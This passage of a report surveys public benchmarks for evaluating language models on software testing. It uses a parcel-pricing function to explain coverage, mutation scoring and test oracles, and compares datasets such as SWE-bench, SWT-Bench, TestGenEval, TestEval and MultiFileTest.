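# The scarcity of public benchmarks for evaluating language models on software testing

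## What a software-testing benchmark has to contain

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking that it does what it should. Testers have to choose because nobody can try every input. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as checking behaviour on a finite set of cases picked from a usually infinite range.

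Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and programming assistants, now write both programs and tests, and researchers compare them with benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a set of tasks, an environment to run them in and a rule for scoring the answers. Most public benchmarks for software ask a model to write or repair code. *TESTGENEVAL* (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024), a benchmark for writing tests, remarked that testing had received far less attention. More testing benchmarks have appeared since, so it matters which kind of scarcity is meant: too few datasets, no agreed way of scoring, or scores that don't measure what they seem to. Telling these apart requires knowing what a testing benchmark needs, which a price list for parcels is enough to illustrate.

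### A parcel function and its tests

A carrier charges 5 for a parcel of at most 10 kg and 8 for a heavier one. In the programming language Python the rule takes four lines:

```
def price(weight):
    if weight <= 10:
        return 5
    return 8
```

This is the code under test, the function, class or program that a test runs and checks. Suppose the programmer first typed `<` instead of `<=`, making the condition "less than 10". This buggy version wrongly returns 8 for a parcel of exactly 10 kg but returns the right price for every other weight.

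A unit test is a short program that runs one small piece of code and checks the result. (Other tests check how several pieces work together, or a whole system.) A unit test for the parcel function might look like this:

```
def test_light_parcel():
    assert price(3) == 5
```

The last line is the assertion, which states what the result must be. If the function returns anything but 5, the test fails. A second test might check that 20 kg costs 8. Coverage is the share of lines or branches of the code under test that the tests execute, where a branch is one of the routes out of a decision. The 3 kg parcel takes the route for light parcels and the 20 kg parcel takes the route for heavy ones, so the two tests reach 100% line and branch coverage. Both tests also pass on the buggy version. They run the wrong comparison, which is all coverage measures, but neither tries the one weight at which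 it gives the wrong result.

A stricter check is to break the code on purpose. A mutant is a copy of the code with one small deliberate fault. In testers' jargon a test "kills" a mutant by failing on it, and a mutant "survives" if every test passes. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Here are four mutants of the correct function, with the result of each test:

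| Mutant | 3 kg costs 5 | 20 kg costs 8 | 10 kg costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at most 10" becomes "less than 10" | passes | passes | fails |
| comparison reversed, to "at least 10" | fails | fails | passes |
| 5 becomes 6 | fails | passes | fails |
| 8 becomes 9 | passes | fails | passes |

The tests at 3 kg and 20 kg kill three of the four mutants, for a mutation score of 75%. The surviving mutant is the programmer's actual bug. The test at 10 kg kills it and raises the score to 100%. That test is also a fail-to-pass test, because it fails on the buggy code and passes on the fixed code.

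*An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) gives the two hypotheses behind mutation testing's use of such small faults: programmers write programs that are nearly correct, and tests that reveal simple errors are also good at revealing complex ones. Either hypothesis could be wrong for a given project, so evidence is needed to show whether a mutation score tracks real bugs.

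### Where the expected answer comes from

If a model is given only the buggy function and asked for a test at exactly 10 kg, it can trace the code and assert that 10 kg costs 8. The test passes, but the assertion is false, and the test will fail when somebody fixes the bug.

This test has the same form as "10 kg costs 5", but the two differ in their test oracle, which is whatever decides that an observed behaviour is right or wrong, such as an assertion, a specification or a crash. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues divide oracles into those that come from a specification, those that testers derive from something else (an earlier version of the program, for example), implicit ones such as "it must not crash", and human judgement. An implicit oracle would miss the bug in the parcel function because the function never crashes. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in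 *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, propose asking what one would point to in defending the verdict. One could defend "10 kg costs 5" with the carrier's price list, but "10 kg costs 8" only with the code. An oracle taken from the code can catch later changes but misses a bug that is already there.

Requiring a test to pass on the present code suits regression testing, which assumes that code is right and guards it against later changes. Regression testing has been the main aim of automatic test generators for decades. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, which draws on work at Meta, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) call the resulting tests "hardening" tests, and call tests that expose a fault in a change "catching" tests. They use the term "Regression Only Trap" for the limitation that a test kept only if it passes on the present code cannot catch a bug in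 that code.

Language models do write tests like "10 kg costs 8" for real software. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example for a Java function that compares two pieces of text. Java can store the text "abc" in more than one type of object, and the function should treat those objects as equal. The buggy version returns "false" for them, and a model that saw this version wrote a test requiring "false".

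How often generated tests enforce a fault depends on how the tests are collected. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects, had a model write tests for the faulty code, and ran each test on the faulty and the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Part of that gap arises because the model revised each test for up to six rounds until it passed on the faulty code, so only tests that still failed after the last round could count as revealing the fault. This procedure is realistic, since existing generators work in much the same way, but the figures do not show how a model would do if warned that the code might be wrong.

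The sorting scheme itself is useful well beyond that experiment. Any test has one of four outcomes on a buggy version and its fix:

| Test | Buggy version | Fixed version | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg costs 5 | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| 10 kg costs 8 | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| 3 kg costs 5 | passes | passes | weak |
| 3 kg costs 7 | fails | fails | invalid |

The 3 kg test is weak only with respect to this bug, since it kills two of the four mutants above. Such tests still matter because they are common. Zhao and colleagues found that most tests that pass on a buggy version also pass on its fix. An earlier measure had counted all of these as misled by the bug. Only running the tests on both versions separates the harmless ones from those that pass only when the bug is present.

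### Four abilities under one name

People use "testing" for several different jobs, and they differ in what the model has to go on.

The most basic task is writing tests for existing code. The model gets the parcel function and must produce a test suite. Jain and colleagues set this task on 1,210 pairs of code and test files from 11 Python projects, and evaluate the suites by coverage and mutation score. Because the model has only the code to consult, the task is close to regression testing.

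Reproducing a reported bug starts from an issue, a written bug report or request filed with a software project, such as "You charged me 8 for a parcel of exactly 10 kg." The issue supplies the oracle, and the model has to turn the issue into a test that fails because of the reported bug. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) is built around this task.

If no customer has complained, the model must both think of trying 10 kg and recognise that 8 is the wrong answer. There is good evidence that finding an unreported bug is a separate skill from fixing one. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 200 web applications, each containing a real bug. (A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps.) The request asked the agent to find and fix the problems in one area of the product, such as board sharing,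 without saying what they were. Five agents passed between 35.0% and 51.5% of the tasks. When the request described the bug instead, all five passed about 96%. In one failed attempt, the agent reached the faulty screen and saw the symptom, but concluded that the behaviour was intended because the project's existing unit tests expected it.

Testing against a specification means writing tests from a description of what the program should do, possibly before any code exists. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents written specifications of 165 applications and asked for complete test suites. The best agent's suites killed 55.5% of the mutants. Yet when agents wrote the applications themselves from the same specifications, the best result passed 93% of the reference tests. The specifications were clear enough for the agents to mostly understand what the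 software should do, since 88% of the generated tests were valid and giving the agents a working copy of the program left the mutation scores unchanged. But their suites were often too small and missed the combinations of inputs that would expose a violation of the specification.

A high score for writing or repairing code is weak evidence that a model can test software, and a high score on one kind of testing does not necessarily mean the model is good at other kinds.

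### Grading code and grading tests

Code benchmarks are usually modeled on *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023). A language model gets an issue and the project's complete code, and must produce a patch, a set of edits that resolves the issue. To build the tasks, the researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept the 2,294 tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning a test that failed before the change and passed after it.

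Grading is then mechanical. The grader applies the model's patch and runs the fail-to-pass tests, along with others (a median of 51 per task) that check that nothing else broke. If all of them pass, the model has resolved the issue. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors to SWE-bench with more programming languages, harder tasks and issues that involve images. The projects' developers had already defined correct behaviour in their tests, so the people who built SWE-bench did not have to. But the method also inherits the faults of those tests. Yao and colleagues object that they can reject a valid fix that takes a different approach.

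In a testing benchmark, the model's answer is itself a test, and running it once on the code isn't enough to grade it. Suppose a function should return a price of 5 for 10 kg, but a bug makes it return 8. A test that expects 8 will pass and a test that expects 5 will fail, even though the second test is the correct one. The grader therefore needs code that is already known to be correct or buggy, such as a known bug with its fix, a set of mutants (copies of the code with deliberately added bugs), or a trusted reference version.

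Mündler and colleagues took their known bugs from SWE-bench and reversed the task. The model writes a test instead of a patch, and they use the developers' patch, which SWE-bench withholds as the solution, to evaluate the test. Let *R* be the project's code before the fix and *R* ∘ *X* the code after applying patch *X*. A test reproduces the issue if it fails on *R* and passes on *R* ∘ *X*. A set of tests succeeds if at least one reproduces the issue and none fails on *R* ∘ *X*.

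Without the second half of that rule, which requires every test in the set to pass on the fixed code, the benchmark would be trivial to beat. A model that didn't know what a 10 kg parcel should cost could submit ten tests, one for each price from 1 to 10. One of them would be a fail-to-pass test, but the other nine would fail on the fixed code, so the whole set is rejected under the rule.

Mutation scores need a similar precaution. The incorrect assertion "10 kg costs 100" fails on every mutant in the parcel table, so it kills all four by a naive count. To avoid this, Egashira and colleagues run each generated test on the reference program and discard any that fail before computing the mutation score. They report the share of tests that pass as a validity rate.

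Some mutants also behave exactly like the original code. If the carrier weighs parcels only in whole kilograms, for example, replacing "at most 10" with "less than 11" changes the code but not its results. No test can kill such an "equivalent" mutant, yet a suite loses marks for missing it. Charoosaei and colleagues deal with this by keeping a mutant only if a model can write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. In TestSuiteBench, the reference tests kill every mutant, so a score of 100% is possible.

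All of this depends on the reference being correct. Suppose a benchmark used the buggy parcel function as its reference and made the mutants from it. One mutant would change "less than 10" to "at most 10", which makes the function correct. A suite with tests at 3 kg and 20 kg plus "10 kg costs 8" passes on the reference and kills all four mutants, so it scores 100%. If the last test is replaced with the correct one, "10 kg costs 5", that test fails on the reference, the filter discards it, and the score drops to 75%. The benchmark would therefore give a higher score to the suite that treats the bug as correct behavior. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) does not compute mutation scores on buggy code for this reason. Mutation testing requires tests that pass on the code under test, so it excludes the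 tests that expose the code's bug.

Even with a sound reference, there are several sensible ways to score the outcomes. A patch either resolves the issue or doesn't, but a test can be correct but irrelevant, run the faulty lines without exposing the fault, or expose it in one case and miss the edge cases. SWT-Bench reports the share of issues reproduced and the coverage of the changed lines, TestGenEval reports coverage and mutation score, and TestSuiteBench reports mutation score and validity. Groups also use different terms for the same kind of test, which one calls "fault-enforcing", another "misguided" and a third "pass-to-fail". At this basic level, the shortage is one of shared standards, without which a score of 50% on one benchmark can't be compared with 50% on another.

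Whatever its scoring rule, a software-testing benchmark needs a runnable environment, which is a packaged copy of a project and its dependencies in which code and tests can be run. Jain and colleagues started from packages made for SWE-bench, but still had to repair by hand those that would not build, then add tools to measure coverage and create mutants. Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks because the developers' own fix did not pass its tests reliably, often because of problems such as a time-out or a server error. Code benchmarks can have this problem too, but a testing benchmark uses the developers' fix to judge the tests a model writes, and it cannot grade them if the fix gives different results on each run.

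Reusing public projects also risks contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, because models train on large amounts of public code. SWE-bench uses the developers' tests to grade a model's code. When a benchmark asks the model to write the tests instead, the developers' tests are correct answers, and they are already available in the project's public repository.

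## How few benchmarks there are, and why others were built first

*Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (Hu, Niu et al., 2025) lists 291 software-engineering benchmarks released before June 2025. It classifies 124 as coding assistance, mostly writing code, and 25 as software testing.

Even 25 is generous, because of how they counted. They collected the benchmarks used in papers that three earlier literature reviews had covered. They then searched nine libraries and search engines for newer ones, and followed citations backwards and forwards until they found nothing new. They included a dataset if its makers had described the tasks and the scoring and somebody had evaluated a language model on it, even if it wasn't made with language models or testing in mind. Thirteen of the benchmarks serve several tasks, which would explain why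 the six category totals add up to 304.

Of the 25 testing benchmarks, 14 concern writing tests. The other 11 cover neighbouring jobs. Four are for fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of automatically generated inputs until something breaks. Two are for testing phone apps through their screens, two for predicting which tests are flaky (they pass or fail unpredictably on unchanged code), two for repairing tests, and one for writing assertions. The 14 sort by origin like this, with the years that Hu and colleagues give:

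| What the makers had in mind | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Testing and repair tools that predate language models | SF110 (2011), Defects4J (2014), DynaMOSA (2018), BugsInPy (2020) |
| Scoring code that a model writes | HumanEval, MBPP and APPS (2021), CodeContests (2022), HumanEval-X (2023) |
| Language models, with test writing as a task | CoderUJB, SWT-Bench and TestBench (2024), TestEval and ProjectTest (2025) |

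SF110 and Defects4J provide real data for software testing. SF110 has 8,784 Java classes to write tests for, and Defects4J began with 357 real bugs from five Java projects, with the buggy and fixed versions of the code for each bug.

The datasets from code generation are a weaker fit. HumanEval holds 164 short Python problems, each with a correct solution and some tests. Giving a model the solution and asking it for the tests turns HumanEval into a rough testing benchmark. But Hu and colleagues point out that single-function problems like these don't resemble work inside a software project. For four of the five datasets, the only score they list is pass@k, which records whether at least one of *k* attempts passes. Passing is a poor measure of a test, as the parcel example showed.

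That leaves five datasets designed for language models. One of them, CoderUJB, is among the thirteen benchmarks that serve several tasks, so only four of the 291 benchmarks mainly measure whether a language model can write tests.

Hu and colleagues' count of four benchmarks is certainly too low, because their table omits TestGenEval, which came out in 2024. The table also wrongly lists SWT-Bench as having 2,294 issues, which is the size of the larger SWE-bench.

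The testing benchmarks also tend to be older. About 40% of the 25 testing benchmarks date from 2022 or later, compared with 76% of all 291 benchmarks.

### Why another survey found only three

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective*, reviewed 178 benchmarks from 461 papers and sorted them by phase of development. About 61% concern implementation, or writing the program. Their testing table has 22 entries, or 12% of the total, compared with 9% for Hu and colleagues.

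The two tables have only SF110 and SWT-Bench in common, even though their percentages are similar. Sixteen of the 22 entries in the table by Wang, Li and colleagues concern vulnerability detection, in which a model has to spot security flaws in code. Three concern defect detection, and the other three concern test generation: SF110, SWT-Bench and Methods2Test, a collection of more than 780,000 Java methods paired with their tests.

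Much of the gap between 14 and three comes from different ways of counting. Hu and colleagues count a dataset under every task that people use it for. Wang, Li and colleagues count each dataset only under the phase it mainly evaluates, so they put HumanEval, MBPP, APPS, CodeContests and HumanEval-X under implementation, and Defects4J and BugsInPy under maintenance, as data for repairing programs. This accounts for seven of the 14.

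Another five (DynaMOSA, CoderUJB, TestBench, TestEval and ProjectTest) are not in their tables, probably because of how the search was worded. It used 20 keyword phrases, including "Automated Testing", but none mentioned unit tests or test generation. TestGenEval is missing here as well.

The surveys also disagree about what counts as testing. Hu and colleagues leave vulnerability detection out of their testing table. This fits the definition used here, because the task is to recognise a flaw rather than write a test, and all but one of the 16 datasets score the model's answer without running any code.

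Wang, Li and colleagues report that C and C++ dominate the testing phase, and suggest that their efficiency suits them to testing with high performance requirements. A simpler explanation is that 11 of the 16 vulnerability datasets counted in that phase use C or C++ alone, while none of the three test-generation datasets does. In Hu and colleagues' list, 12 of the 14 entries use only Python or only Java, so someone who wants to evaluate tests for Rust or Go will find almost nothing in either survey.

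Combining the two lists and adding TestGenEval gives at least 16 public datasets for test generation by 2025. Six of them were new, were made for language models, and included test writing as a task.

### Too few, no standard, or not valid

People who call testing benchmarks scarce may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Scarcity may mean that there are few datasets. The counts support this, but the ratio of five coding benchmarks to one testing benchmark exaggerates the gap, because many coding benchmarks are variants of one another. Wang, Li and colleagues list at least six that extend or translate HumanEval, and four that rework Spider, a set of database questions. Testing researchers can also adapt existing benchmarks, as Mündler and colleagues did with SWE-bench. A few good datasets would be enough for someone who needs to score unit tests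 for Python functions.

They may mean that researchers have no shared standard and use different data or scoring methods, so their results can't be compared. More datasets won't fix this and could make it worse. A popular dataset isn't a standard either, because people can score tests on it differently. Hu and colleagues list five ways people have scored tests on Defects4J: whether they run, how closely their text resembles a reference, line coverage, branch coverage and the number of bugs they detect.

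The choice among these makes a great difference, so saying that a model "scored well on Defects4J" is unclear unless the choice is stated. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, gives several results on Defects4J. TestART, a tool that repairs a model's faulty tests, reached a pass rate of 78.55%. Another team fine-tuned a range of models (trained them further on examples of the task), and the best pass rate was 36.02%. The model that found the most bugs in that team's comparison detected 8 of 163, and fewer than 1% of its failing tests pointed to a real bug.

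Scarcity may also mean that few datasets are valid, in the sense that a high score shows the model can do the job. A benchmark could be widely used and have an agreed scoring rule without being valid. Hu and colleagues warn that the bugs in Defects4J and similar collections are often neatly isolated, whereas real bugs can involve several interacting parts of a program. They also warn that models may have already seen the answers. Wang, Li and colleagues record no protection against this for any of their three test-generation datasets.

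If there are too few datasets, researchers need to build more. If there is no standard, they need to agree on which existing datasets to use. If the problem is validity, they need to check whether scores measure what people want to know, and may have to stop using a popular dataset that fails this check.

### How the complaint has changed

*Software Testing with Large Language Models* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) raised all three complaints together. It reviewed 102 studies and found "no widely recognized benchmarks" for generating unit tests, with different studies using different datasets. The six benchmarks counted above that were designed for language models all date from 2024 or later, so none of them existed when the review was published.

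The same survey shows why it isn't enough for a benchmark to be well known. Program repair did have two well-known benchmarks, Defects4J and QuixBugs. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, could fix 39 of the 40 Python bugs in QuixBugs. On a set of deep-learning programs taken from the question site Stack Overflow, automatic repair fixed 16 of 72. The two sets differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap, but Wang, Huang and colleagues reasonably concluded that a near-perfect score on QuixBugs is little evidence that a model can fix everyday bugs.

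By September 2025, the emphasis had moved towards standards. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (Augusto, Bertolino and colleagues, 2025) mapped 130 articles and recorded what data each one used. Researchers had made their own data in 17% of the articles, compared with 12.6% that used Defects4J, the most popular public dataset named in the paper, and 5% that used HumanEval.

Some kinds of testing had more benchmarks than others. Augusto and colleagues mention several unit-testing datasets that researchers had recently made for language models. But they found that tests of a whole system, such as those that click through an application's screens, still had no well-established benchmark. Some of the work on system tests concerns moving them from one framework or application to another, and every article on this used its own data.

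Chu and colleagues became more cautious about new benchmarks and metrics as they revised their survey of unit-test generation. An earlier version presented TestGenEval, ProjectTest and CLOVER as an answer to contamination, because these benchmarks would test models on unseen or harder code. It also recommended that researchers make coverage, mutation score and bug detection their main measures. The September 2026 version says the new benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks, but adds that a task's complexity doesn't show whether a model has seen it before. It describes coverage and mutation scores as dependent on the purpose of the test, and cites Zhao and colleagues' finding that these scores are unreliable when the model has worked from buggy code. Its abstract lists benchmark validity among the open concerns.

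Public benchmarks for software testing are arguably no longer scarce. Hu and colleagues' table lists five datasets made for language models that include test writing as a task, all dating from 2024 to mid-2025. TestSuiteBench and SWEeper-Bench, both from 2026, have since added data for testing against a specification and for finding unreported bugs. The research is also young. Augusto and colleagues found 14 articles from 2023 and 84 from 2024. A field growing that fast was unlikely to have mature benchmarks already, so the delay of about three years after HumanEval doesn't need a deep explanation.

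Someone evaluating a model in late 2026 can find public benchmarks for unit testing in Python and Java, and for reproducing reported bugs in Python. Benchmarks are still scarce for less common languages and other kinds of testing, which later parts of the report cover one by one.

The complaint about standards still holds everywhere. Chu and colleagues observe that studies test different programs and define success differently, which complicates even comparisons between a language model and a conventional test generator. The complaint about validity also holds, and it matters more now than in 2023 because there are now benchmarks whose scores can mislead people.

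### Why coding came first

Coding benchmarks came first partly because they can use existing tests to grade models. Programming contest sites publish problems with tests, and APPS gathered roughly 10,000 such problems with more than 130,000 test cases. SWE-bench likewise reuses developers' tests. Anyone can then run these tests to score models automatically and rank them on a leaderboard. A benchmark that grades the tests models write also needs bugs for those tests to catch, and finding or creating the bugs takes more work.

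Wang, Li and colleagues describe the same preference for easily scored tasks in software design. They found no public benchmark for designing a program's overall architecture or its databases, and attribute this to the difficulty of scoring open-ended work objectively. Benchmarks do exist for user interfaces, but they test whether models can find or describe existing screens. These tasks have fixed reference answers, so they are easier to score than original designs.

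Popular benchmarks then become more popular, because developers with a new model have reason to report results on the same benchmarks as their rivals. Of the 461 papers in that survey, 62 used HumanEval, more than any other benchmark, while 46 used MBPP, 23 used APPS and 13 used Defects4J. Shared platforms can also make a benchmark more popular. POJ-104, a set of programs for detecting duplicated code, became a default on CodeXGLUE, a widely used collection of coding tasks.

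The usage figures show which kinds of benchmark a builder could expect people to use, but none of this proves that leaderboards delayed testing benchmarks. HumanEval could lead the table simply because it was early and easy to run.

Many software engineers had little use for a public ranking because they wanted to know whether a tool would help with their own product. Meta's TestGen-LLM, for example, proposes additions to existing tests and keeps only those that build, pass repeatedly and increase coverage. Its success rate was slightly higher on Facebook's code than on Instagram's, and its developers suggested this might be because Facebook had roughly ten times as many human-written tests. If results can differ between two products of the same company, a manager at another company has good reason to trust a trial on their own code more than a public score, though such a trial produces nothing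 that outsiders can use.

Confidentiality also makes testing benchmarks harder to build. Wang, Huang and colleagues report that most software organisations avoid commercial language models because of data privacy, and prefer to adapt open ones with their own data. Hu and colleagues add that companies treat their software requirements as confidential, so academics rarely see them. They are discussing benchmarks for requirements, but the point applies to testing too, because a written requirement can serve as a test oracle, as the carrier's price list did. Public repositories contain plenty of code and tests that pass on it, but the documents that could show the code is wrong often stay inside the company.

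The fear of contamination has since given researchers another reason to keep data private or pick obscure projects. Augusto and colleagues cite proposals to evaluate on private datasets for this reason. Chu and colleagues describe a team that chose projects without publicly accessible tests, so that a model could not simply reproduce the tests. These precautions are sensible, and private data may make the scores more valid. But other researchers can't run their own tools on the same private tasks, which weakens shared standards.

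Habit explains much of the rest. Augusto and colleagues found that unit-test researchers generally reuse the datasets that earlier leading approaches used for the same programming language. One popular choice for Python is called Pynguin, which is also the name of a test generator. Hu and colleagues list DynaMOSA as a benchmark of 346 Java classes, which were themselves selected from SF110, two contests for testing tools and a set from an earlier paper by the same authors.

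Researchers have a sound reason to keep using the same dataset. To show that a new tool beats an old one, they have to run both on the same programs. Chu and colleagues can compare TestART's pass rate of 78.55% with the 60.05% of an earlier tool, ChatUniTest, because both figures come from Defects4J. Each such comparison gives the next researcher another reason to stay with Defects4J. A new dataset starts with no results, so its first users must run every rival tool on it themselves before they can compare scores.

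## Data for writing tests of existing code

Writing tests for existing code has the most public data of the four kinds of testing, at least for Python. What this data mainly lacks is shared standards. Datasets differ in how much code the model is given, how many attempts it gets and whether a test with a wrong assertion still counts. These differences can have a large effect on scores. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o covered 98.65% of the lines on one benchmark and 35.2% on another. Most of these datasets measure regression testing, so a high score is little evidence that a model would detect a bug already in the code.

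### Borrowed collections

Defects4J has the longest record of published results. Version 2.0 contains 835 bugs from 17 projects. According to *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018), each bug comes with the buggy code, the fixed code, and a handwritten test suite in which at least one test exposes the bug.

Researchers who use Defects4J for test writing must choose which code to show the model. *Unit Test Case Generation with Transformers and Focal Context* (2020) used 5,278 methods (functions that belong to a class) from five of the projects, and checked whether the generated tests compiled, ran and were correct. None of those checks involved the recorded bugs. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) used only methods that developers had changed to fix a recorded bug. It also excluded methods that aren't public, which reduced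 the data to 778 methods and 413 bugs, about half of the collection.

Choosing methods this way reveals part of the answer, since a tester doesn't normally know which method contains a bug. The task also depends on which version of the code the model sees. It is regression testing if the model sees the fixed version, with the buggy version standing in for a later mistake, and bug finding if the model sees the buggy version. A detection rate on Defects4J means little unless the researchers state how they chose the methods and which version they showed the model.

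SF110 is a varied set of Java classes from SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source software. The classes have no recorded faults, so researchers score tests by their coverage or by the mutants they detect. Hu and colleagues give the size of SF110 as 8,784 classes, while *XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026) lists a size of 182. The smaller number presumably refers to a sample, and scores on different samples aren't comparable.

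*A Systematic Approach for Assessing Large Language Model's Test Case Generation Capability* (Chang and Shirazi, 2025) describes each HumanEval task as including a solution, tests and a docstring, which is a short description of the function. The docstring matters most for test writing because it can serve as an oracle. If the model sees it, the evaluation partly measures testing against a specification; otherwise, it measures regression testing. The supplied tests are also an unreliable standard for evaluation. Chang and Shirazi describe EvalPlus, a project that added many tests because those in existing code benchmarks were too few and too weak.

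Chang and Shirazi generate small programs by filling templates with conditions and calculations, instead of borrowing data. The evaluator picks the conditions, so they can check whether a model tries the boundary value, such as 10 kg in the parcel example. GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model found boundaries in simple conditions well enough but had trouble with arithmetic. Programs this small are useful for diagnosing a weakness, but not for predicting performance on a real project.

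### Puzzles and single functions

For *TESTEVAL*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a purpose-made dataset from LeetCode, a site of programming puzzles. They started with 3,123 Python solutions, kept those with many branches and removed near-duplicates, leaving 210 programs. Each program comes with its puzzle's description, without the example tests that a model could have copied.

Seventeen models attempted three tasks. For overall coverage, a model writes 20 tests, one at a time, and the score is the share of lines or branches that the tests reach together. For targeted coverage, it writes one test to reach a particular line or branch. For path coverage, it writes one test that makes the program take five given branches in a row. Paths matter because some bugs appear only on one combination of branches, such as a division by zero that happens only if the program skips two earlier steps.

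To see whether naming the target helped, the researchers also checked how often a model's first test from the overall task happened to hit it. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Task | Told the target | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| All lines, 20 tests | – | 98.65% |
| One given line | 80.97% | 71.49% |
| One given branch | 80.87% | 68.26% |
| One given path | 56.67% | 58.43% |

Overall coverage was already near its ceiling in 2024, so it can't distinguish between current models. The targeted tasks are more informative. On branches that fewer than 40% of random inputs reached, naming the target branch raised GPT-4o's success from 35% to 66%. Naming a path helped little, if at all, and none of the 17 models gained more than five percentage points from it.

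TestEval uses LeetCode programs, which are unlike most professional code, but Wang, Yang and colleagues give reasonable grounds for choosing them. The programs average 13.35 on cyclomatic complexity, a measure that rises with the number of branches and loops, compared with 5.85 for an earlier set of real Python code. They also run without setup. TestEval is therefore a good test of whether a model can work out which inputs reach which parts of a program, though it poorly measures almost everything else a tester does.

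In *TestBench*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2024) objected that the LeetCode functions call only built-in functions and standard libraries, whereas more than 70% of functions in open-source projects depend on other code. They picked 108 Java functions from nine GitHub projects and gave the model the function alone, the whole class around it, or an outline of the class with the function bodies removed. They checked whether each test had valid syntax, compiled and passed, and measured how much code it covered and how many mutants it killed.

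Both the outline and the whole class helped models write tests that compiled. But only GPT-4, the largest of the three models, made good use of the whole class. CodeLlama, the smallest, did better with the outline, apparently because the extra code interfered with its test writing. Anyone who reports a score should therefore also report the context the model was given.

TestBench takes its 108 functions from nine projects, but 35 of the functions come from a single repository of standard algorithms. Those 35 resemble LeetCode puzzles, so the benchmark is less realistic than the number of projects suggests. The published scores cover three models from 2023, so they aren't useful for comparison with a current model.

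### Whole files from real projects

In TestGenEval's main task, the model sees a whole source file and writes a complete test file for it. In test completion, it also sees part of the developers' test file and adds a single test. The developers' test files contain 68,647 tests in total. A smaller version with 160 pairs of code and test files gives similar scores and costs less to run.

GPT-4o came out best in Jain and colleagues' first experiments, with 35.2% coverage and a mutation score of 18.8%. Test completion looked much easier. Codestral, a smaller model, wrote a passing final test for 74.3% of the files within five attempts. But no model's final test raised coverage by more than half a percentage point on average, because the tests mostly repeated what the suite already covered. A pass rate is nearly worthless as a score for that task. (For the wider job of maintaining a test file,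 *TAM-Eval* (2026) scores the change in coverage and mutation score instead.)

### Why high coverage did not carry over

GPT-4o could write 20 tests on TestEval, but this explains little of why it did better there, since a single test covered 90% of a program's lines on average. One well-chosen input can run most of a puzzle solution, while a file in a real project may contain dozens of functions, each of which needs its own tests.

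The scoring rules explain more. TestEval counts the lines that a test reaches even if its assertion is wrong, and only 53% of GPT-4o's tests in the overall task had a correct assertion. TestGenEval counts only tests that pass. GPT-4o wrote no passing test for 36% of the files, so those files counted as zero in its average coverage of 35.2%. Dividing 35.2 by 0.64 gives a rough estimate of 55% coverage for the remaining files. That isn't far below the 60.4% that the developers' own tests reach on the median file, though the files for which GPT-4o wrote a passing test were probably easier.

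Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) repaired failing tests by hand in *MultiFileTest*, which provides the best evidence on why so many tests fail. Their benchmark, originally called ProjectTest, has 20 small projects in each of Python, Java and JavaScript. Each project has 2 to 15 interdependent files and fewer than 1,600 lines in total, so the model can be given all of it at once. The scores are the share of projects whose tests run at all, the share of tests that are correct, and line and branch coverage.

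Many test suites failed for trivial reasons. A wrong file path could stop every test from running, or one missing import (a line that loads other code) could make several good tests fail together. The researchers corrected only mistakes of this kind, which took two to six lines per project on average, and left the assertions alone. Separately, they showed each model its error messages and let it try to repair its own tests. Line coverage changed like this:

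| Model and language | As first written | After the model's repair | After repair by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, Java | 15% | 26% | 40% |
| CodeLlama, Python | 41% | 5% | 61% |
| GPT-o1, JavaScript | 87% | 47% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.0-Pro, Python | 76% | 87% | 91% |
| Gemini-3.0-Pro, Java | 58% | 61% | 60% |

A few wrong lines kept GPT-4-Turbo's Java tests from achieving most of their potential coverage. Self-repair sometimes made the results worse. CodeLlama often wrote advice on fixing the errors instead of corrected tests, and GPT-o1 returned far fewer tests than it had first written. Gemini-3.0-Pro, the newest of the three Google and OpenAI models in the table, gained almost nothing from repairs in Java. The missing 40% of its coverage must have other causes, such as functions that it never tried to test.

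So a low score on real projects can mean that a model chooses poor inputs, or only that it can't connect its tests to the project. Comparing coverage before and after a mechanical repair distinguishes the two, which is the main reason to use MultiFileTest. The benchmark can't show whether the tests would detect a fault, because it has no mutants or known bugs. Its Java projects are also tiny, averaging 292 lines across about five files.

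### TestGenEval two years on

Coding agents can make mechanical repairs themselves by running the tests and reading the errors. *TestForge* (2025), an early agent of this kind, reached 44.4% coverage and a 33.8% mutation score on TestGenEval, at a cost of $0.63 per file.

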